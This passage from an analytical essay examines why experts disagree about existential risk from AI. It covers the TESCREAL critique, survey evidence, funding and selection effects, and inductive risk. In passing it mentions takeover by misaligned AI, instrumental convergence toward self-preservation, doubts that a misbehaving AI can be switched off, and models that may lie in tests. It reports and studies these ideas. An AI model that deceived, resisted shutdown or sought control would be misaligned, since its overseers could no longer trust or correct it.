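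Brennan isn't much troubled by the label. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and Brennan is all for religion if working together for a better world is enough to make a community one. A more combative reply, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, appeared on a forum for effective altruists. It traces Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and the coming of God's kingdom. That history may be right, but this is the same kind of argument as the one it answers and has the same weakness.

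The religious charge is also easy to make, even for people who face it themselves. In April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused people who warn of AI doom of preaching for "an apocalypse cult". The suspect had named Yudkowsky as an influence, though Yudkowsky and most other safety advocates condemned the attack. Torres counts Andreessen and Yudkowsky as members of the same faith.

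### Counting whose harms matter

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro accept Gebru and Torres's genealogy and extend the thesis by trying to measure how that lineage has shaped AI safety research. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought defines the human being as the white, bourgeois man. They expected to find that safety researchers treat threats to "humanity" as catastrophe and harm to Black people as mere bias, and they stated beforehand which results would count against this hypothesis.

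They then had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

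Part of this gap comes from how the papers were sorted. Each paper could go into only one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, while the definition of safety covered misalignment, misuse, loss of control and similar topics. A paper mainly about racial harm would therefore be classed as ethics almost automatically. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and call the definitions a design choice, since they object to how narrow the usual definition is. Even so, 8 in 2,182 is strikingly low, because a paper on misuse could easily have mentioned race in passing.

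Three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers carried 55% of those focused on race, but the count can't show why. Safety researchers may have inherited an indifference to race from the eugenicists, or people who study race and AI may send their work to the conferences that specialise in it. Either way, the figures describe what a field studies, and someone could agree with every forecast it makes while thinking its priorities badly wrong.

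### Replies to the bundle

Brennan, a rationalist writer who knows many of the people in question, agrees with Gebru and Torres more than one might expect. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but in Brennan's view they share several assumptions that most people would find odd: human minds are not special, the future will get very strange very quickly, AI will strongly shape that future, and intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose quarrels would puzzle a medieval peasant until someone explained liberal democracy. The acronym can similarly help outsiders see the assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share.

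Brennan objects that Torres infers the beliefs of everyone taking part in a conversation from the premises behind it. Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means following a chain of strange arguments for a while and then refusing to go further. Some accept the case for worrying about AI but deny that a huge population of worse-off people could be better than a small, happy one. Others work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to malaria charities. People stop at different points, and Brennan admits that hardly anyone can explain why they stopped where they did.

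Much of Torres's case that the bundle is dangerous consists of thought experiments, such as Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in extinction risk could outweigh the certain deaths of many people now alive. Brennan replies that moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these. But Brennan also says that the danger comes from effective altruists' unusual willingness to act on philosophical conclusions outside the classroom. The absence of atrocities so far is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't fully answer someone who worries about what people would do if they took such calculations seriously.

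Brennan's view that the real disagreement is factual is less convincing. It conflicts with a later passage, in which Brennan writes that Torres and the longtermists disagree "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. A factual disagreement may well separate longtermists from people who think AI is overhyped, but Torres does not think it is overhyped.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, attack the TESCREAL thesis from the left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they call it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They also defend their own version of futurism. Both appeared on Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), which discussed the limits of "bourgeois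 futurism" and what the left could put in its place.

Hughes's institute, IEET, is a fairly good counterexample. IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism* recalls two decades of promoting a universal basic income as an answer to technological unemployment and working on how to regulate human genetic engineering. The Extropians wanted free markets, not governments, to steer the future, so nobody could comfortably support both programmes. Hughes's hopes for technology also don't commit him to an extreme forecast. Years ago, in a series of posts that The New Atlantis discussed, he argued that transhumanists swing between fatalism about progress and fatalism about doom, and he looked for a position that treats neither as inevitable.

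It is still too harsh to call Gebru and Torres's account a conspiracy theory. They rely heavily on manifestos, grants and investments that anyone can look up, and they allow that many participants are unaware of the whole. But Hughes and Sennesh are right that a single label hides political differences. The ideology has both a free-market and a redistributive wing, so it would be strange to use it to explain a person's view of AI without saying which part is responsible.

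Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that polemic is in the eye of the beholder, and that there is good reason to be upset. The dates support Lazar, because the worry predates the movements, though they may have revived, organised and funded it. The 1955 proposal that launched the field of AI already aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thought, 33 years before the Extropy Institute opened. Alan Turing had voiced the worry even earlier, in a 1951 lecture. He said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which appeared in 1872, eleven years before Galton coined the word "eugenics".

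### What the thesis predicts

If techno-utopian movements produced the worry in its present form, their members should have roughly similar estimates of the risk, people outside the movements should be much less worried, and believers should resist any proposal to stop AI, since they need it for their utopia. Gebru and Torres do not explicitly make these predictions, and a careful defender of the thesis might reject one or two. But if all three are false, it is hard to say what the thesis explains about the forecast.

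Members of these movements do not share an estimate of the risk. Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history. It is hard to argue that critics have wrongly grouped Andreessen with these movements, because his own Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList" for a while, as *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (Torres, 2023) reports.

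Torres regards the disagreement between effective altruists and accelerationists as a family dispute, and told Religion News Service that "family disputes can be vicious." In Torres's account, the two groups differ about timing, but both want to colonise space and build a civilisation spanning many galaxies. Some of them may well share those goals, but if people with the same goals make opposite forecasts, the goals don't determine the forecast.

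A weaker version of the prediction does better. The risk can be split into two factors:

probability of catastrophe = probability that AI becomes extremely powerful × probability of catastrophe if it does

The assumptions that Brennan lists mostly affect the first factor. Suppose an outsider puts the factors at 20% and 10%, which makes the risk 2%. If she joined the rationalists and became convinced that extremely powerful AI was 90% likely, her estimate would rise to 9% without any change in how dangerous she thought such an AI would be. An outlook could therefore inflate someone's estimate quite a lot, but even complete certainty about the first factor would raise hers only to 10%. That is five times where she started, while the gap between the concerned and the sceptics in Rosenberg and Karger's study was more than 160-fold. To get near Yudkowsky's estimate, she would also have to change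 her mind about the second factor, and Andreessen's example suggests that the bundle doesn't push people's views on that factor in any particular direction.

(Andreessen may not even share the first factor. Brennan told Religion News Service that he expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was, whereas many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make us immortal. This sits awkwardly with the claim in Brennan's own essay that both men expect the future to get very strange very quickly. If the interview is right, the members of the bundle have less in common than either Torres or the essay supposes.)

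Two of the most prominent people who warn of catastrophe, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made their names in neural networks, not in transhumanism or effective altruism. In an interview that Silva and Oduro quote disapprovingly, Hinton called the possibility that digital intelligence will replace us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

A defender of the claim could reply that Hinton and Bengio got the worry from these movements, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been publishing the arguments for years before either man spoke out. This may be at least partly true. If so, the movements helped spread the worry, but people could evidently adopt it without the utopian hopes that, according to the claim, caused it.

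Another way to defend the claim is to count apparent outsiders as members of these movements. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists Hinton with Bostrom, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky among "cyberlibertarians from the industry and the academia", and associates their warnings with an ideology generally hostile to democratic institutions. If voicing the worry is enough to make someone a member, the prediction that worried people will be members is true by definition and gives no evidence about where the worry came from.

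*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) reports Hinton's view that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in disposition and mood, not over anything technical, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". If he is even partly serious, one of the most cited experts on the concerned side doesn't think his own estimate rests on the evidence alone. This doesn't support the TESCREAL thesis, however, which attributes the worry to techno-utopianism rather than temperament. If anything, a gloomy temperament works against utopian hopes.

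In 2021, the thesis's best prediction seemed to be that believers in a technological utopia would refuse to stop developing AI. Cremer and Kemp noted that existential risk researchers would consider holding back dangerous biological research, but mostly asked how to build AI safely. They blamed the techno-utopian approach for this difference, which is reasonable, because more people have expected a utopia from AI than from engineered viruses.

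Some later events fit this claim. Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023 and founded an AI company, xAI, three months later. People who left OpenAI because they thought it was too careless about safety founded Anthropic, which builds the same kind of system. Silva and Oduro conclude that the threat of apocalypse makes members of the bundle want to build AGI first.

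But the pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which Gebru and Torres place inside the bundle, and others went much further. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on building superintelligent AI. If the prediction had been right, MIRI would have been one of the least likely groups to want a ban. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares the futures that different groups imagine, contrasts MIRI's wish for international coordination with Andreessen's belief that the real enemies are stagnation, fear and overregulation.

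Yudkowsky objects to building AGI with our current understanding, but he might welcome it if people learned to control it. He therefore fits the prediction if it means only that believers want AI eventually. But a person who wants AI eventually could still ban it tomorrow for as long as necessary, so this version of the prediction can't explain anyone's reluctance to stop.

In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. His values seem to have stayed much the same since then, and Brennan calls him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have met. But he changed his view of whether anyone could make a superintelligent machine safe. He is only one man, and he could have changed his mind for bad reasons. Still, his hope for utopia didn't hold his fear in check, although the thesis would lead us to expect that it would.

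Brennan's account of Bay Area parties supports the same conclusion. They told Religion News Service that they regularly go to gatherings where about half of the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. The guests share friends, forums and very often funders, yet these surroundings haven't led them to agree on whether anyone should be building AGI.

### A critic who expects catastrophe

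Torres blames the worry on ideology but does not think the danger is small. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres wrote that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly a matter of time, and that technology is far more likely to cause our extinction than to save us from it. They have supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. In 2026 they said that any attempt to realise the techno-utopian vision would end in human extinction, and that even in the best case the race to AGI leaves our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".

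Torres and Yudkowsky both think the companies now racing to build AGI are likely to end humanity, and both want them to stop. A policymaker who believed either of them would have much the same reason to act.

Torres and Brennan mean different things by "extinction", because Torres counts replacement by posthumans as extinction even if the posthumans flourish. Brennan objects that an uploaded mind with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences would still be Brennan. Torres could reject this, and no forecast about AI could settle which of them is right.

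## Recruitment, money and shared opinion as sources of belief

People who already worry about AI risk may apply for jobs in AI safety, donors may pay for the work, and colleagues may pick up one another's opinions. Any of these could push researchers' average estimate of the risk above what the evidence supports, even if none of them is a transhumanist and all of them reason in good faith.

### Who joins

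Selection requires only that people disagree and can choose their careers. Suppose 1,000 computer science students have all seen the same evidence about AI, and 700 put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 200 at 10% and 100 at 40%. Their average estimate is 6.7%. Suppose also that each student's chance of joining AI safety equals their estimate, so that more worried students are more likely to join. Then 7 students join from the first group, 20 from the second and 40 from the third. The average estimate among these 67 recruits is 27%, about four times the average for all 1,000 students, although nobody has learned anything new.

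The best way to test whether recruits were already worried about AI risk when they joined would be to follow them over time. If they give high estimates of the risk on their first day and the same estimates five years later, they were worried before they arrived. If their estimates rise as they study, they may have learned something, but they may also have adopted their colleagues' opinions. An easier method is to survey a large group of experts who didn't choose their jobs because of AI risk.

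In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2,778 responses in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power (10% on one version of the question). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the group wrote to about 20,000 people and got a response rate of 15%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients had no reason to expect questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

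That is good evidence that the 5% did not result from worried people being more likely to respond. Sceptics may still have stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part because many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll in which people like him made up about 10% of those who didn't respond. If that share is right, if all of them would have answered zero, and if the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, then the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received. AI Impacts says that the 45th percentile was also 5%.

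The survey's 5% is well below the 20% that the concerned group gave in Rosenberg and Karger's study. The survey supports the claim that ordinary AI researchers see a real risk, but it doesn't support the higher figures common among specialists, and selection may explain much of the difference.

The latest large survey of AI researchers seems to point the other way. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the replies they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. Asked what worried them most about AI, 3% of researchers named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, which the survey counted separately. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse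 and misinformation.

These results don't contradict the 5% median, because a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about fake news. But the combination is odd for anyone who ranks problems by multiplying probability by harm, since a 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected 400 million deaths. Perhaps many researchers don't take their own 5% very seriously, or don't think about risk in this way.

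O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey, by asking for probabilities, treats researchers as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts replies that the O'Donovan team had a much lower response rate, reported no effort to measure who had declined, and left out about 20% of the completed questionnaires. Both complaints are fair. Each team also found AI researchers somewhat closer to its own outlook than the other team did.

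### Selection or knowledge?

Specialists may give higher estimates because they know more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for this by asking AI experts how well they knew certain ideas from safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. One of the ideas was "instrumental convergence", the claim that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Only 21% knew it fairly well or better, while 63% had never heard of it or had merely heard the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.)

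The experts who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned. "Scalable oversight" means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among experts who knew the term well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

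This may be true, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because people who fear AI have more reason to read about it. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They need to know terms like instrumental convergence for their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried about AI.

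Field also found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to conclude that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works.

One part of the survey could have distinguished between the two explanations. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. If knowing the arguments makes people worry, the warnings should have had more effect than the article. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but by too little to rule out chance, and experts responded similarly to all four texts. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes.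 The experiment could therefore have detected a large change in opinion, but probably not a modest one.

A live event in March 2026 had more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of people who came to hear Soares present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the argument with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised objections, and then took audience questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

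The audience was therefore very worried before Soares spoke. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 had given a mean of 16.2% on a similar question, about 34 points lower, while the event added only about 6 points. Part of the 34-point gap has other causes, since the Harvard audience was told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had improved a great deal since 2023. Still, self-selection probably explains much more of the audience's worry than the event does.

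Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This pattern would be expected if the arguments were good and the experts already knew them, but a skilful talk can also persuade beginners of something false. The study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic speak for an hour, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

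Kestin and Soares found no link between how much attendees already knew about the subject and how worried they were when they arrived, whereas Field found that familiarity and concern went together. Selection could explain why Kestin and Soares found no link. People might attend such an event because they know the subject or because it already frightens them, while those who know little and aren't worried stay at home. The beginners who attend would then be unusually worried, which can hide a link between knowledge and worry that exists among people in general.

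The same puzzle arises among AI researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff may know better, because they can see systems that nobody outside has used. But they also chose to work where they expected the fastest progress, and their employers profit when others expect it too.

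### Who pays

Donors can shape a field without bribing anyone, by paying people who already agree with them to write papers, teach courses and hire staff, while people who disagree earn their living some other way. This produces more research that warns of AI risk, even if every researcher's estimate of that risk is the same as it would have been without the money.

Cremer and Kemp collected figures up to December 2021. By then Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. This was nearly twice the $99 million it had given for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin backed a $25 million AI safety programme there.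 Some donors also hold advisory positions in the institutes they support, which gives them influence beyond the grants.

More money came in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, set up a grant-making body called the Future Fund. It paid for organisations, research and media projects, and closed when FTX went bankrupt later that year. Public funders then contributed too. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA who studies the AI safety community, said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the community had helped to create grant pools of around $20 million at the US National Science Foundation. She estimated that the community's own philanthropies held hundreds of millions of dollars.

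Some of the money from people who worry about AI funds companies that develop it. Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic, more than Open Philanthropy had granted by December 2021 for AI risk, biosecurity and other global catastrophic risks combined.

If funding sustained the worry about AI risk, losing a major funder when FTX collapsed should have weakened it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) instead describes the community as "still going strong" afterwards. This was only a rough test, because other donors remained and ChatGPT came out within weeks of the bankruptcy, giving people a new reason to worry. A foundation could run a better test by asking all its applicants for their estimates of the risk before it decides on grants, and again some years later. If those who narrowly won a grant had become more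 worried than those who narrowly missed one, the money, or the career it paid for, would be a likely cause.

AI Impacts denies slanting its survey to please its funders, arguing in part that money for such work has been easy to find. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of corruption, but a weaker one to the charge of selection, because donors who readily fund one kind of question will get more answers to it than to others. Cremer and Kemp's paper shows that such funding does not produce complete agreement. When they wrote it, Cremer worked at an institute that had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and Kemp worked at one that the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn had helped to found.

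### Who listens to whom

It is often sensible to adopt the opinion of someone who knows more than you do. The trouble starts when an outsider counts both opinions as separate evidence. If the errors of *n* people have an average correlation of *r* with one another, then the average of their estimates is only as reliable as this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, 50 experts provide about as much information as two independent ones. So 50 worried researchers who all learned the subject from the same few books may tell us little more than two of them would, and the same is true of 50 sceptics who all read each other's work.

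*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an extreme case of the problem, in which 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The models have no careers to protect, but developers train them on overlapping collections of human writing, so their answers may largely repeat what people had already published rather than provide 241 independent opinions.

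Ahmed and her colleagues have described how opinions spread among people. They began in 2022 by examining whom the Future Fund supported, then analysed four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community" with its own values and methods of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforce each other. In their example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and takes a job building language models, while reading safety papers on the same forums in her spare time.

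On the podcast, Ahmed added that many recruits come from a few mostly technical subjects and share a small canon of books by Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill. Much of the research is posted on web forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it. A mistake could plausibly spread this way, but a good argument would too, and we can't tell from this description alone which has happened.

Ahmed's own history includes some evidence that concern about AI risk doesn't come purely from deferring to others. She told Overthink that many sceptics on the fringes of these communities suddenly became very concerned when they saw what ChatGPT could do. They had been close enough to hear the arguments but hadn't adopted their neighbours' worry. They seem to have changed their minds because of ChatGPT's performance, which is evidence, though they may have overreacted to it.

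A community can also guard against shared mistakes by checking its work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent check of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample was small and only one person classified the papers, so the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Most of the papers concern techniques for training and testing AI, so a lack of checking in them provides little direct evidence about forecasts of extinction.

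Outsiders could do some of the checking, but they rarely work with insiders. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences. They used keywords to sort the papers and their authors into the two fields, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

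The split is real but less complete than the 83.1% suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. Some of the separation may come from training. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers, found that the technical ones collaborated less across disciplines. Ethics researchers in Roytburg and Miller's network also worked mostly within their own camp, in 68.2% of their collaborations, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers. If insularity is a reason to distrust the safety camp's estimates, it is therefore nearly as strong a reason to distrust the ethics camp's doubts. Co-authorship data also can't establish what any of these researchers believe.

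Asking people to set aside their colleagues' opinions is a more direct way to look for deference. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked them to answer as far as possible from their own picture of the world. Many held the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but he found more opposition to such views than he had expected. This suggests that the community is less uniform than it looks. To measure deference, an interviewer would have to ask each person for two numerical estimates, their own and the one they would give after taking everyone else's into account, and compare them.

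### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics who describe warnings of AI doom as marketing think that the leaders of AI companies do not believe the warnings at all. Ahmed, who calls the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt, points out that John McCarthy credited himself with coining the term "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Neither example shows that fear of extinction helps to sell anything. Alexander replies that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. That is a problem for the marketing claim, and so is the fact that a company has obvious commercial reasons to play the risk down.

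A company's actions when caution hurts its business are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are. If its warnings were only advertising, we would expect it to keep issuing them but avoid acting on them when that would hurt its business. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

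A six-week training delay puts Anthropic at a real disadvantage against rivals that haven't stopped, but the disadvantage is smaller than it sounds. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and some customers may prefer a company with a reputation for caution. The benefit to everyone else looks even smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

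That estimate measures what the world gains from the delay, so it doesn't prove that the delay is a stunt. A test of sincerity depends on what Anthropic gives up, and a company can give up a lot for something that achieves little. The delay is modest evidence against the claim that the warnings are only marketing. A sacrifice that Anthropic made without announcing it, or one large enough to push it out of the group of leading companies, would be much stronger evidence.

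Complete sincerity would rebut the accusation of lying, but Amodei could still have a mistaken estimate, because selection and deference also affect what honest people believe. A researcher who adopted the worry from her friends might turn down a large salary because of it just as readily as one who reached it by studying the evidence. Insincerity would not show that the risk is small either, since a locksmith might warn about burglary only to sell locks in a town where burglary is common.

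## How values set the standard of proof

Sceptics often say there is no evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. People worried about AI risk often answer that waiting for proof would mean waiting too long. Two sincere people who had read the same research and owed nothing to friends or funders could still have this argument, because they would have to decide how much evidence is enough. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, which is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The worse an error would be, the more evidence a sensible person wants before risking it.

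### Rudner and Jeffrey

Rudner (1953) made the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A chemist who accepts that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison needs to be surer than an inspector who accepts that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought the point applied to all of science. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form.

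Three years later Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine and concludes that it is very probably free of active virus. That probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead either the doctor or the vet. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should instead give both of them the probability and let each decide.

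Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and so has still judged that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view, and he admitted that actual science does not appear to fit that view, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without giving them a probability.

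Jeffrey's division of labour fits the AI debate better than it fits physics, because forecasters already publish probabilities of catastrophe and leave governments to decide what to do about them. It may still be too simple, since Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers cannot in practice avoid value judgements, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

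### How small a probability is enough

Someone who has a probability can decide what to do by comparing expected costs. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss that a precaution would avert if the catastrophe were coming, and *C* the cost of the precaution, which we pay either way. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average and acting costs *C*, so we should act when

p > C / L

Jeffrey uses this kind of reasoning to defend Socrates, who urged people to seek knowledge even though he couldn't prove they would find any. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, a chance of about one in a thousand is enough to justify looking, so Socrates doesn't have to believe he will succeed. In the same way, a person can support precautions against an AI catastrophe while thinking it almost certainly won't happen.

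Two ministers could agree that there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people, and that a five-year ban on training larger models would prevent it, but disagree about how much harm the ban would do. One might think it would do as much harm as 8 million deaths, mostly by delaying new medicines, while the other might put the harm at 400 million deaths.

| | Cost of the ban | Probability needed to justify it | Decision at 1% |
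|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | 8 million lives | 0.1% | Ban |
| Second minister | 400 million lives | 5% | No ban |

The two ministers have the same forecast and count the same lives. In public, though, the second will probably say that the evidence of danger is too weak, and the first will say that it is more than strong enough, so listeners would think they disagree about AI. Evidence still matters to both of them, since the second would change sides if the risk turned out to be 6%, and the first would if it turned out to be 0.05%. If the ban had only an even chance of working, the loss averted would halve and both thresholds would double.

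The ministers' disagreement about costs is partly about facts, such as how many medicines a ban would delay, and partly about values, such as how to weigh lost freedom or prosperity against deaths. Hope for what AI could do also raises the standard of proof for stopping it. A person who expects AI to cure most diseases should want more evidence before agreeing to stop it than a person who expects slightly better search engines.

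### Judgement calls behind the number

Jeffrey's proposal keeps values out of science only if scientists can work out the probability without them. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argues that they often can't. Her main example is research on whether dioxin, a pollutant, causes cancer.

In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they dosed rats with dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Other pathologists reread the slides of the female rats in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings produced different tumour counts from the same slides. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify what they saw, so they took votes, and an article about the exercise described four votes out of seven as a consensus. The state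 of Maine relaxed its rules as a result.

Pathologists reading slides to judge whether dioxin causes cancer must adopt some policy on borderline growths. Counting them all as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting none makes it look safer and may expose the public to harm. Douglas thinks that pathologists who can foresee the consequences of each error should weigh them.

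Scientists also disagreed about what the study could show, because it had only about 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, it would add an average of half a case to the group, too little to detect. When the lowest dose produced no significant increase, some scientists inferred that small doses were safe, and others that the study was too small to tell. The disagreement mattered because countries that assumed a safe dose permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

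The absence of an AI catastrophe so far may also be very weak evidence against a serious risk. If the risk were 10% over 75 years, spread evenly, the chance of getting through any five of those years unharmed would still be about 99.3%. Values can also affect how researchers classify borderline results when they test AI systems. When a model gives a false answer despite having the information to answer correctly, one researcher may record a mistake and another a lie, depending partly on whether they worry more about missing a dangerous system or raising a false alarm.

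People's values can therefore sometimes properly affect their probabilities, but Douglas allows this only when they are weighing how bad different errors would be. She insists that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument, and she supports keeping pathologists from knowing which rats received which dose where possible. (With dioxin it wasn't fully possible, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver.) A forecaster may lean towards caution when the evidence is ambiguous, provided that she says so. Otherwise a government that adds its own margin of safety will count the same caution twice.

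### Hidden assumptions in the journals

Critics who say that the case for AI catastrophe lacks evidence can now cite a systematic review, *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). On 27 September 2024, the three reviewers searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They got 233 results, removed 45 duplicates, and discarded anything that was not in English or not mainly about the subject, which left 81 papers. At least two of the reviewers read each paper, looking for the unstated assumptions that made a catastrophe seem plausible.

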